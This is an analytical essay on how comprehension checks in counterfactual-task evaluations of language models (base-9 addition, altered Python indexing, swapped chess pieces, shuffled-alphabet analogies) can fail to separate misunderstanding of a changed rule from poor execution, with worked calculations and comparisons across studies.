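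A rough calculation shows by how much. Let $u$ be the share of check items on which a model applies the new indexing, and $e$ the share of those that it then evaluates correctly. A model that ignores the new rule gets every item wrong, so the check score is

$$s = u \times e, \quad\text{which means}\quad u = \frac{s}{e} \geq s.$$

One can estimate $e$ from the same one-liners in ordinary Python. Claude got 85.1% of those right and 37.3% of the ThonPy ones, which gives a $u$ of about 44%. For GPT-4, the correction is less than one point. But models have had far more practice with Python, so $e$ is probably lower in ThonPy, which would make $u$ higher. Nobody can measure $e$ in ThonPy without first knowing which items the model applied the rule to. $e$ is also a small-scale version of the skill that the main task should measure.

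The calculation also assumes that every right answer comes from applying the rule. But a model might get some items right by imitating a worked example, such as the near-identical one in the ThonPy prompt, and the check would then overstate its understanding.

### When the check is as hard as the task

The check for the word-order task is the task itself with shorter sentences. In the task, the model has to find the main verb and its subject in a sentence with rearranged words. In the check, it has to put a three-word sentence back into English order, which Wu and colleagues call equivalent to identifying the subject, verb and object.

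PaLM-2 could do badly on the check, which is a short version of the task, and still do better on the task itself. When sentences put the verb first, then the subject and the object, it got only 8% of the check right without chain of thought and 29% with it. According to Wu and colleagues, it often swapped the two people, turning "calls tom lucas" into "lucas calls tom" instead of "tom calls lucas". On the task, it found the verb and subject in 48% and 56% of such sentences, compared with 40% and 35% in ordinary English. When the object came first and the subject last, it got at least 94% of the check right but no more than 37% of the task.

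A difference between the two kinds of sentences may explain this. The task uses real sentences, whose meaning often shows which word is the subject. In Wu and colleagues' example about Japan opening its doors to the world, only Japan could be doing the opening. The check sentences are shorter but lack this clue, since either person could be the subject.

The SET check also fails the requirement that a check be much simpler than the task. Under the ordinary rules, GPT-4 without chain of thought found the missing card in all 100 games, but it was right only 89% of the time when asked whether three given cards form a valid set. These errors can't come from misunderstanding a changed condition, because the rules hadn't changed.

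GPT-4 was not the only model to show this pattern. Testing the four models with and without chain of thought gives eight comparisons under the ordinary rules. In four of them, the model scored lower on the check than on the task, even though guessing would score about 50% on the check and picking one of the ten remaining cards at random would score about 10% on the task.

The task may be easier because it allows for partial mistakes. A model that misjudges one attribute can still pick the right card if the other nine cards fit less well. In the check, one misjudged attribute can turn a yes into a no. When the model doesn't write out its steps, it must also combine its judgments of all four attributes into a one-word answer. The check prompt included advice to verify the rules for each attribute in turn, which was more specific than the advice in the task prompt. With chain of thought, GPT-4's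 check score rose to 100% under the ordinary rules and from 74% to 96% under the altered one, so most of its failures on the altered check without chain of thought were probably failures to apply a rule it had understood.

### When copying is enough

A simpler check can avoid such problems, but the model may be able to pass it by repeating the prompt. For ThonPy, researchers could ask which position the first item of a list has, without using a program, but the prompt already states that positions start from 1. Asking for the highest digit in base 9 has the same weakness, because the prompt lists the digits.

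Naming the changed condition correctly doesn't show that a model understands it. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) records the number base of each arithmetic problem as its own variable, so researchers could score it separately from the answer. But "base 8" appears in the question, and a model can find the phrase without knowing how it changes the arithmetic.

Two of Wu and colleagues' own checks have this fault. A model can pass the spatial check by copying coordinates. The chess check takes slightly more effort. The prompt states that the bishops now stand where the knights used to be, so a model that knows ordinary chess can answer by naming the knights' usual squares.

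Judging an opening takes much more than answering the check. In ordinary chess, White can move a knight to f3 on the second move. After the swap, the knights start on c1 and f1, and neither can reach f3, but the one on f1 can go to e3. The model has to combine the new squares with the way each piece moves and keep track of the board as the pieces move. Passing the check is weak evidence that it can do this. With chain of thought, Claude's score on the altered check rose from 50% to 100%, but its accuracy on the altered openings went from 50.0% to 50.4%, no better than guessing.

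A check that only requires copying is still useful when a model fails it. With the directions rotated by 270 degrees, PaLM-2 without chain of thought reported the stated coordinates correctly only 39% of the time, compared with 100% for the other arrangements. Because copying takes so little skill, this kind of failure suggests a problem with the condition itself.

If a check requires the model to use the condition, a wrong answer may come from a lack of the skill that the task measures, not from misunderstanding the condition. Making the check easier reduces this problem but increases the chance that the model can answer correctly without understanding. For example, if the check requires only that the model repeat the condition, the model may copy it from the prompt.

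### Demands that a test does not aim to measure

Developmental psychologists have long faced a similar problem. A young child who has an ability may still fail a test of it because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Psychologists call these obstacles task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

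The researchers tested each ability in two ways, one more demanding than the other. For analogies between rows of digits and for trick questions, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 comes to mind first. For predicting the next word and recognizing grammatical sentences, the researchers either asked the model a question about the text or read off the probabilities it assigned to the words.

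The models generally did better when the demands were lower, and the difference tended to be smaller for larger models. This link with size was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for the trick questions. In one family of models, Pythia, the difference hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank also tested two of the abilities in a single 7-billion-parameter model at different points in its training, and both appeared earlier with the easier methods.

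Whether a step counts as an auxiliary demand depends on what a test should measure. Carrying in base 9 is part of the skill that an addition test measures, but it is an auxiliary demand in a comprehension check, which should measure only whether the model has understood which base to use. If Hu and Frank's result extends to such checks, the scores understate weaker models' understanding the most. Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 may then have understood base 9 better than their check scores suggest. However, Hu and Frank did not test comprehension checks, and their models were not trained to follow instructions.

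Hu and Frank's easier method would also work for the successor question. Researchers could compare the probabilities that a model assigns to 80 and 79 as the number after 78. The model would not have to produce the number, but it would still have to work out the carry. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which is why Hu and Frank left out closed models.

Later studies have found other demands of this kind. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* argues that counting is one such demand in analogies with a reordered alphabet. Another is reading unfamiliar digits. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that models calculate much less accurately when the numbers are in less common scripts or formats, although the arithmetic is identical. Giving the models solved examples or a list matching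 each digit to its usual form greatly narrowed the gap.

That remedy worked, but models given the conversion rule in *KhatianDoc* did worse than a constant guess. One likely reason is that converting from base 16 takes arithmetic, while matching digits doesn't. Researchers can remove an auxiliary demand by supplying information only if the information is easy to use.

### Is the dilemma unavoidable?

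*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as agents on tasks that used a computer or a simulated two-armed robot. Each task had an arbitrary rule about how to reach the goal, such as which cards to mark or in what order to stack objects. Every task had three versions with the same goal and starting point but different rules, so an agent that followed a fixed habit could succeed at most at one of them.

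The comprehension check was a multiple-choice question about the rule. The agent answered it after watching a video demonstration and before taking any action. The researchers asked it in a separate copy of the conversation, so the answer could not influence the agent's later work.

This design largely avoids both faults. The agent can't copy the answer, because the video shows someone following the rule without stating it. The agent also doesn't have to click through an application or move a robot arm to answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks and 98.0% of those about robot tasks, but it completed only 57.7% of the computer tasks and 19.6% of the robot tasks. Without any rule, it completed 5.4% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks, so it could rarely have succeeded by guessing the rule.

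The answer options may still have helped the models, because choosing a rule from a list is easier than working it out and describing it, and some options may be implausible from the start. Asking the same questions without the video would show how many the models can get right by elimination.

In the video design, the check can be separated from the task because recognizing a rule about stacking takes different abilities from moving the blocks. A check on base 9 addition can't be separated from the task in this way. Suppose researchers copied the video design by showing a model a few solved sums, such as 17+5=23, and asking which base they are in. To answer, the model would have to notice that 7 and 5 leave 3 after a carry, which is the same step it needs to compute 47+35.

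## What does a passed or failed check show about the accuracy gap?

Although the successor question overlaps with addition, its score still limits how much of an accuracy gap misunderstanding can explain. For example, GPT-4 with chain of thought got 98.2% of sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9, a gap of almost 60 percentage points, and it scored 90% on the comprehension check. How much of this gap could come from misunderstanding the base depends on how understanding affects the model's accuracy on sums, and two simple assumptions about this lead to very different answers. Wu and colleagues published these scores but did not make the calculations below.

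GPT-4's 90% check score needs adjusting first, because only the carry items show which base a model is using. Its accuracy on those items was 80% if all 20 of its mistakes fell on them, 90% if the mistakes were split equally between them and the numbers ending in 0, and 100% if all the mistakes fell on the numbers ending in 0.

### If understanding is all or nothing

Suppose that each time GPT-4 reads a prompt, it either takes in the base or misses it completely. Suppose also that once it has taken in the base, it adds as well as it does in base 10. When it misses the base it gets nothing right, because the test includes only sums whose answers differ between the two bases. If $u$ is the share of prompts on which it takes in the base, then

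$$\text{predicted accuracy} = u \times 98.2\%.$$

The predicted accuracy is about 79% if $u$ is 80%, and about 88% if $u$ is 90%. GPT-4's actual accuracy was 38.6%. On this account, misunderstanding accounts for at most 20 of the 60 points lost. To explain the whole gap, GPT-4 would have to miss the base on 61% of the sums, and its check score could then have been at most about 70%.

This account assumes that GPT-4 fails to understand the base no more often in the sums than in the check. That may be too generous, since the check prompt includes a hint to count and the sums don't. The account also assumes that a model that understands the base will use it throughout. A trace from Nguyen and colleagues is a counterexample. For 66+50 in base 7, it correctly includes the step of writing 4 and carrying 1, but it ends with the base-10 answer, 116.

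### If small errors add up

The other possibility is that GPT-4 always knows the base but sometimes slips in applying it. Suppose a sum contains $n$ steps that depend on the base, each step succeeds as often as a check item does, and one slip spoils the answer. Then

$$0.9^n = 0.386 \ \Rightarrow\ n \approx 9, \qquad 0.8^n = 0.386 \ \Rightarrow\ n \approx 4.$$

If a model got each step right 90% of the time, about nine steps would be enough to bring it down to GPT-4's score. At 80%, four steps would be enough. A model could therefore do well on the check and badly on the sums just because a sum has more steps at which it can make an error.

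It is debatable whether a two-digit sum has that many steps. A carry item takes roughly the work of one column. Two columns at 80% each give 64%, which would account for 34 points of the 60-point gap. For accuracy to fall to 38.6%, the model would have to get each column right only 62% of the time. That is plausible, since the sums contain many digit pairs that the check never tests. A model that converts to base 10 and back also has more steps to complete.

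The success rates can be multiplied even when slips aren't independent of each other, provided each rate is the chance that a step succeeds when everything before it was right. Slips often aren't independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models become more likely to make a mistake when the preceding text contains more of their own mistakes, although this did not happen with the Qwen3 models that reason before answering. But one slip already makes a sum wrong, so further slips make no difference. Liu and colleagues use the same point in a proof that the product holds for multi-step tasks.

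The assumption that a model can't repair a slip matters more. When Nguyen and colleagues made the same small model start its reasoning with "Okay", it compared the results of two methods and rechecked its steps before giving the right answer, 146. A model that checks its work this way will lose less accuracy to repeated slips than the formula predicts.

Longer sums partly test the two accounts, because the accounts predict different scores for longer numbers even when both match GPT-4's two-digit score in base 9. One account matches that score by assuming that GPT-4 understands the base on 39% of sums, and the other by assuming that it gets each column right 62% of the time.

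| Digits per number | Predicted if understanding is all or nothing | Predicted if slips add up by column | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 24 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 33 | 15 | 14.6 |

The first account fits the three-digit sums and the second fits the four-digit ones. In bases 11 and 16, neither account fits. If GPT-4 added each column as accurately in long sums as in short ones, it should have got about 32% of four-digit sums right in base 11 and 55% in base 16, but it got 8.9% and 9.1%. It apparently makes more errors per column in long sums.

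GPT-3.5's results in base 8 are harder to explain by either account. It scored 96.5% on the check but got only 12.6% of the sums right. If it got each step right 96.5% of the time, a sum would need about 58 steps for accuracy to fall that far. If all the mistakes were on carry items, the rate would be 93%, and a sum would still need about 29 steps. A two-digit sum has far fewer. The all-or-nothing account predicts an accuracy of at least 92%, which is also far too high. Most of GPT-3.5's difficulty must therefore come from something the check doesn't measure, such as digit sums other than 7+1.

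### What a failed check leaves open

A low check score makes the sums much harder to interpret. Let $a$ be the accuracy on altered sums, $u$ the share of sums on which the model takes in the base, and $q$ its accuracy on just those sums. Then

$$a = u \times q, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{a}{u}.$$

Researchers want to know $q$ because it describes the model's skill apart from any misunderstanding. The check gives a lower limit for $u$, because a model that gets a carry item right has probably understood the base. If $s$ is the check score in percent, the model got at least $2s - 100$ percent of the carry items right. Dividing $a$ by that share gives the highest possible value of $q$. The table lists this maximum, in percent, for each model with chain of thought.

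| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 | Actual accuracy in base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63 | 48 | 69 | 74 | 98.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 18 | 23 | 19 | 99.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | 5 | no limit | no limit | 12 | 98.7 |
| PaLM-2 | 37 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 82.2 |

GPT-4's skill in base 9 thus lies between 39% and 48%, whatever its 20 mistakes on the check were. For Claude, the range runs from about 1% to 100%. Claude may have been able to add perfectly in base 9 but almost never understood that it was supposed to, or it may have understood every time and been unable to do it.

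Wu and colleagues reply that some gaps are too large for misunderstanding to explain. Size alone is a poor argument, because Claude's drop in base 9 is the largest of all and also one of the two cases where the check is least informative.

In most other cases, though, the conclusion is better supported than the check scores suggest. GPT-3.5 scored 56% on the check in base 11, which guarantees only 12 correct carry items, but it got so few sums right that its skill could be no higher than 23%. PaLM-2 scored 72% on the same check, which looks like a fail, but its skill in that base could hardly exceed 1%. If these models sometimes failed the check because they couldn't carry, they understood the base more often than their check scores suggest, and their skill was even lower.

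PaLM-2's figures for bases 8 and 9 are less reliable because its guaranteed minimum was three correct carry items in base 8 and seven in base 9, and a model could get that many right by luck. All the figures also depend on the assumption that a model understands the base at least as often in the sums as in the check.

The calculation is simpler for ThonPy because every check item distinguishes the new indexing from the old. With chain of thought, GPT-4 could have answered correctly on at most 27% of the programs where it applied the new rule, compared with 73.5% in Python. For GPT-3.5, the maximum is 41%, compared with 54.0%. Misunderstanding the new rule could therefore account for about 30 points of GPT-3.5's 43-point accuracy gap, but fewer than three points of GPT-4's 49-point gap.

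Their other reply, that a failed check can itself be a sign of overfitting, doesn't settle the matter for Claude either. If Claude failed because it overlooked an instruction, the failure is evidence about how it reads prompts, and we still don't know how well it can add.

### When a pass does not carry over

The limits in the table change if the models answer without chain of thought. Claude's accuracy on the base-16 sums rises from 6.6% to 32.4%, and the maximum for its skill rises from 12% to 59%. Both calculations have to use the same check score, so they can't show whether being told to think step by step made Claude worse at adding in base 16 or made it lose track of the base.

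Nguyen and colleagues found that an even smaller change can matter. They gave small reasoning models the wording of Wu and colleagues' base-addition prompt, and the models usually reasoned straight through without checking their work. When the researchers forced the reasoning to begin with a word such as "Okay", the models backtracked and verified more, and accuracy rose by up to 60%, even though the description of the base was the same. So a model that passes a check in one reply may well go wrong on the task in the next.

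A model can also pass the check and fail the task within the same reply. In the spatial task, the model has to give coordinates for both the four compass directions and the objects. When the directions were rotated by 180 degrees, GPT-4 listed them correctly every time but placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of rooms. Under the all-or-nothing account, it should have placed them correctly in about 98% of rooms, as it did with the usual directions.

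### What an average score hides

A check score of 90% can mean that a model has a 90% chance of getting each item right, or that it is always right on 90% of the items and always wrong on the rest. GPT-4's score in base 9 could easily come from the second pattern. Only nine of the 100 carry items have one or two digits, like the numbers in the sums, and the other 91 have three or four. Eleven items need more than one carry, as when 188 becomes 200. If GPT-4 failed on all eleven, they would make up more than half of its mistakes and would suggest trouble with chains of carries, not with the base.

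Repeated attempts can reveal such patterns. If every problem had the same chance of success on every attempt, a model that got 14% right at the first attempt would solve 99% within 32 attempts. The model that started at 14% on Liu and colleagues' six-digit multiplications in base 7 reached only 84%, so its chance of success must have varied widely between problems. The smallest model got 8% of three-digit additions right at the first attempt, which on the same assumption would rise to about 93% after 32 attempts. It reached 98%, so its errors were not tied to particular problems, whether it missed the base or slipped in the arithmetic.

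The average on the main task can be just as ambiguous. GPT-4's 53.6% on the altered chess openings could mean that it can't play by the new setup at all and is guessing. It would also have scored 53.6% if it remembered the swapped pieces for 61% of the openings and judged those as well as it judged ordinary ones, because forgetting the swap makes every answer wrong. Its perfect check score was supposed to rule out this second explanation, but GPT-4 could name the starting squares when asked and still forget them while following four moves.

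The published averages for ThonPy don't show whether check and task results are connected. Per-prompt results could, since five check items follow each program in the same prompt. GPT-4 scored 90.9% on the check, which is about 68 mistakes on 750 items. If each mistake was in a different prompt, GPT-4 answered all five items correctly in 55% of the prompts. If the mistakes came in clusters of five, it did so in 91%. Clustered mistakes would suggest that GPT-4 missed the rule in a few prompts, while scattered ones would look more like slips.

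### Keeping only the items that pass

Even with item-by-item results, discarding every program on which the model failed the check and recalculating the gap from the rest can bias the result. Social scientists often do something similar. They ask participants a question, known as a manipulation check, to find out whether they noticed or understood what the experiment changed, and drop those who answer wrongly. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain why this is a mistake in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable, but dropping people because of something the experiment affected makes the groups different again. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. Equal pass rates do not rule out this bias, because different kinds of people may fail under each condition.

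Montgomery and colleagues showed a related problem in an experiment with about 1,200 people, who read a short biography of a judge. Half of them also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Among people who saw her politics as close to their own, however, it appeared to raise support by 0.26 points. This apparent increase came from comparing different sorts of people. The endorsement made her seem more conservative, so those who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative to begin with than those who felt close to her without reading about it.

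The same thing can happen with programs. In the following invented example, a model always understands ThonPy's indexing but often makes mistakes on the check items after working through a long program. Half of the programs are short and half are long. All figures are percentages.

| | Short programs | Long programs | All programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in Python | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Accuracy in ThonPy | 80 | 20 | 50 |
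| Passes the ThonPy check | 90 | 30 | 60 |

The true accuracy gap between Python and ThonPy is 20 points. If researchers keep only the programs on which the model passes the check, three-quarters of the remaining ThonPy programs are short, and accuracy across all the remaining ones is 65%. Compared with 70% in Python, the gap then appears to be only five points. The model never misunderstood anything in this example, so researchers would be wrong to conclude that misunderstanding had caused most of the original gap.

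Researchers can run a language model on the same program under both rules, whereas in a study of people they can't observe how a treated person would have behaved without the treatment. In the example, the model gets 80% of the retained programs right in Python, so a fair comparison on those programs gives a gap of 15 points. This is the correct gap for them, although they are easier than average. Using the same programs still doesn't remove differences between individual replies. If a reply that happens to begin with "Okay" is more careful throughout, it is more likely both to pass the check and to get the program right.

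Montgomery and colleagues recommend measuring attention before the treatment, but a question about an altered rule can only come after the rule. Two of their other remedies are easier to adopt. The first is to compare everyone as assigned, whether or not they took in the treatment. Here that means reporting accuracy on all items, as Wu and colleagues do alongside the check score. The second is to calculate the largest and smallest effects possible given the missing information, much like the range from 39% to 48% for GPT-4 in base 9.

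### Unequal difficulty

Even a perfect check can't show that the altered task is as easy as the original. Wu and colleagues mention that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer. For addition, these differences are small. Base 11 has 121 pairs of digits to add, base 10 has 100 and base 9 has 81, and about 45% of the pairs produce a carry in each base. The extra digit doesn't predict the results either, since GPT-4 did better in base 11 than in base 9.

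The choice of test items makes a larger difference. Wu and colleagues filtered out the base-9 sums that have the same answer in base 10, which are exactly the sums that need no carry. Every base-9 sum in the test therefore needs at least one carry, while about 24% of randomly drawn base-10 sums need none. About 81% of the base-9 answers have three digits, compared with 60% in base 10. Without the filter, the base-9 figure would be 61%.

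This makes the base-9 test harder, but not by enough to matter for GPT-4. It made mistakes on only 1.8% of the base-10 sums, so even if all of those involved carrying, it would still have got more than 97% of the carrying sums right. The comparison doesn't account for reasons other than the number of digits or carries that may make a column harder in base 9, such as having to subtract nine instead of dropping the first digit of a familiar total.

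The melody task has a more serious problem. If a model represents a tune as a series of scale positions, every key should be about equally easy. But if it uses the musicians' two-step method of recalling the note in C major (the usual key in this test) and then shifting it, it can succeed only when it recalls the original note correctly.

The check asks for a given note of the new key's scale, so it measures something very close to the second step. With chain of thought, GPT-4 named 64.3% of the notes correctly in C major and scored 94.3% on the check. If it used the two-step method and the steps succeeded independently, it should have named about 61% correctly in the other keys, but it named 44.9%. The extra step would then explain about four points of the 19-point gap between C major and the other keys. This estimate is rough because the C major score is based on 56 notes and the model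 must also work out the original note's position in the scale.

Wu and colleagues add that the prompt does not require the two-step method. They suggest that a model that relies on it may have learned the tune too narrowly. This is a fair point about melodies, but it changes what the gap measures, because a musician who transposes from a familiar key has a general skill, even if it is slower and more error-prone.

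### What worked examples improve

Wu and colleagues also tested whether solved examples in the prompt would close the gap. They gave GPT-4 up to 16 solved addition problems with the reasoning written out. Its accuracy changed as follows (in %).

| Examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
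| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

With 16 examples, the gap disappeared in base 8 and shrank to between 11 and 13 points in the other bases. Wu and colleagues emphasize the remaining gap and doubt that more examples would close it, because the improvement was leveling off. One could equally emphasize how much the gap shrank. Accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% without further training, which a model with no general skill at addition could hardly have achieved.

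The result doesn't directly show what improved. Each example repeats the base and the list of digits, which should help a model that had missed them. It also works through the procedure column by column, giving the digit sum in the right base, the digit to write and the carry, which should help a model that had understood the base but kept making mistakes in the procedure.

If GPT-4 understood that it was working in base 9 on at least 80% of the sums given without examples, perfect understanding alone could have raised its accuracy to at most 48%, the limit found earlier. One example was enough to reach that figure, so any improvement beyond it would have to come from better execution. In base 8, the limit is 63%, and a single example raised GPT-4's accuracy to 97.3%. This again assumes that GPT-4 understood the base as often in the sums as in the check. If it missed the base more often in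 the sums, where it had no hint to count, better understanding could explain more of the rise.

The drop in bases 11 and 16 after one example also suggests a problem with execution. A correct example can hardly have made the base less clear, yet accuracy in base 11 fell by more than half. Wu and colleagues suspect that the letters used as digits in these bases caused the drop. It may also have occurred because the examples give each digit sum without any working, as in "5+8=12" for base 11. If GPT-4 had been converting to base 10 and back, it would have lost those steps by copying the shorter style. Wu and colleagues did not ask the successor question with the examples in the prompt. If the check score had stayed near 90% while accuracy on the sums more than doubled, that would have been good evidence that the examples mainly improved execution.

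## How did the problem shape the dispute over analogy tests?

In a dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy, the central difficulty was again telling misunderstanding from poor execution. The dispute concerns letter-string analogies, puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s as a simple setting for studying how people make analogies. If abcd changes to abce, how should ijkl change? Most people answer ijkm, because the last letter of abcd moved forward one place in the alphabet. Researchers usually count ijke as wrong, though it is also defensible because it follows the rule "replace the last letter with e".

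In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. On average, GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times as high as the students'. It also beat the average of 40 students on digit matrices, which are grids of numbers with one entry missing. Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically on these tests, so Webb and colleagues concluded that a general ability to reason by analogy had emerged from its training on text.

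De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the study with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, and replicated the digit-matrix results. Critics also mostly accepted the scores, but doubted that the models would do as well on puzzles that looked less like their training text.

### An easier version of the same analogy

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 had learned from similar puzzles, because websites discuss letter-string puzzles and ChatGPT could produce examples when asked. They shuffled the alphabet into the order xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e (shown here in groups of five letters) and widened the interval from one place to two. In some puzzles, a letter now moves two places instead of one, and in others the whole string uses every second letter.

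| Type of puzzle | Ordinary alphabet, interval 1 | Shuffled alphabet, interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | ijkl → ijklm | tnjr → tnjra |
| Successor: move the last letter forward | ijkl → ijkm | tnjr → tnja |
| Predecessor: move the first letter back | ijkl → hjkl | njrq → zjrq |
| Remove a repeated letter | ijkklm → ijklm | ttjqhg → tjqhg |
| Fix a wrong letter | ijkxm → ijklm | tjphg → tjqhg |
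| Sort | kjmli → ijklm | jtqhg → tjqhg |

With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types, all except removing a repeated letter and sorting. A group of 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the ordinary ones.

Hodel and West gave GPT-3 two easier sets of puzzles to check whether it could handle the changes at all. One used the ordinary alphabet but called it a "fictional alphabet", and the other used the shuffled alphabet with an interval of 1. They judged that GPT-3 could process the changes if its accuracy was at least 30% of the original level. For example, if it had solved 80% of the ordinary puzzles, it would need to solve 24% of these.

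The first set tests whether the extra sentence confuses the model. It can't show whether the model understands a new alphabet, because the alphabet hasn't changed. The second set is almost the same as the main test, but tnjr becomes tnjq instead of tnja. Both require the model to infer the change from an example, find r in the shuffled alphabet and move along from there. A failure on the second set is therefore as hard to interpret as a failure on the main test.

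Passing the check also creates a problem, because a model that solves analogies in a shuffled alphabet has done much of what the critics doubted it could do. The low threshold makes this worse, since a fall from 80% to 24% would count as a pass on the check but as evidence against general reasoning in the main test.

Hodel and West treated GPT-3's success at removing repeated letters and sorting as another comprehension check. But removing the repeated letter turns ttjqhg into tjqhg whatever the order of the alphabet, so a model that ignored the new order would still get it right. Sorting does depend on the order. The results of the easier set are also unclear. According to the text, predecessor puzzles were the only type below the 30% threshold, but according to a figure caption, removing and sorting were the only types that did not exceed 20% accuracy.

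### Asking for the next letter

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, separated the check from the task more clearly. They gave the model the altered alphabet and asked which letter came before or after a given one, so it had no example to interpret or rule to infer. They made 28 altered alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and built others from symbols such as punctuation marks.

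Lewis and Mitchell also avoided a fault of the base-9 check, which combined questions that reveal the model's number base with questions that don't. If only e and m have swapped places, g still follows f, so a correct answer doesn't show which alphabet the model used. They therefore reported separate scores for pairs that included a moved letter. The table gives these scores from their longer paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), beside accuracy on the simplest analogies (all in %).

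| | Next letter, moved pairs | Previous letter, moved pairs | Analogies, all alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not asked | not asked | 75.4 |
| GPT-3 | 82 | not asked | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | 75 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 97 | 45.2 |

GPT-4 answered nearly every check question correctly but scored 30 points lower than people on the analogies. The last column includes puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, so it understates how badly the models did on puzzles in altered alphabets. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant across the alphabets, but the models' accuracy fell, and it fell most when symbols replaced letters.

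People had a large advantage only on the simplest puzzles. When the new string differed from the example in one further way, for instance by running backward, people solved 35.8% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 27.1%. Instead of the next-letter question, people got attention checks, which tested whether they were reading the instructions.

GPT-3.5's 75% for previous letters is an average of four very different results. In the breakdown that Lewis and Mitchell published first, it got 49% right when two letters had moved, 72% for five, 92% for ten and 87% for twenty. It did worst when the alphabet was closest to normal, perhaps because it was more likely to miss a small change and answer from the ordinary alphabet. The average gives each group equal weight, although alphabets with two moved letters supplied only 28 of the 360 questions. Weighting by question would raise the score to about 83%.

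By a rough calculation, GPT-4's errors on the check can explain only a little of its trouble with the puzzles. A successor puzzle takes about two lookups, one to see how the letter in the example moved and one to find the answer. If each lookup succeeded 97% of the time, GPT-4 would still get both right in about 94% of puzzles.

GPT-4 could pass the check by naming the next letter in the new alphabet, but its wrong answers show that it sometimes went back to the ordinary alphabet when solving an analogy. Lewis and Mitchell examined about 160 errors from each of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and 184 from people. Some of the models' errors came from using the ordinary alphabet, a mistake that very few people made.

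### Finding the blank

In the same paper, Lewis and Mitchell tested the models on digit matrices. A simple one has a row of three 2s, a row of three 5s, and a last row with two 6s and a blank. The blank is always at the bottom right in the original test, but they moved it to a random position. To check whether the models could locate the blank, they asked where the missing element was in a simple matrix, once for each of the nine possible positions. GPT-4 was right nine times and GPT-3.5 six times.

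| | Blank at bottom right | Blank anywhere | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Both models scored about 33 percentage points lower when the blank was moved, while people scored slightly higher. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference for the models or for people, so unfamiliar characters were not the problem.

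Finding a blank takes none of the reasoning needed to fill it, so this check overlaps with its task far less than the one Hodel and West used. But nine questions about a single easy matrix is a very small sample. If the two models were equally good at finding the blank, GPT-3.5 would still have made all three mistakes about one time in ten.

If we take the scores at face value, GPT-3.5 missed the blank a third of the time. That alone would lower its accuracy from 81% to 54%, explaining 27 of the 33 points it lost. But missing the blank would explain none of GPT-4's loss. Since the two models fell by the same amount, it seems more likely that they shared some other difficulty. For example, they may have been worse at using numbers that come after the blank.

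### Does the task need counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu accept that the models did badly on the altered letter strings. In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, they argue that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the shuffled alphabet, which requires counting along a list. Difficulty with counting could explain the low scores without any failure of analogical reasoning.

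They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. If bfzt changes to bfzn, for example, the model has to change pdic in the same way. In the shuffled alphabet, b, f, z and t are letters 6 to 9 and n is letter 10, so the change is from 6, 7, 8, 9 to 6, 7, 8, 10. The letters of pdic are 21 to 24, so the answer is 21, 22, 23, 25, which spells pdis. GPT-4 wrote code to find the positions without being told to.

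The researchers gave this version 60 puzzles at each interval, ten of each type. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of 99 people at interval 1 and another 97 at interval 2. The 2025 journal version of *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* adds a control, in which GPT-4 without code solved 21.7% of the puzzles and the version with code solved 22.5% when told not to use it. The improvement therefore came from running code, not from another difference between the versions. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step also helped, but GPT-4 still did worse than people.

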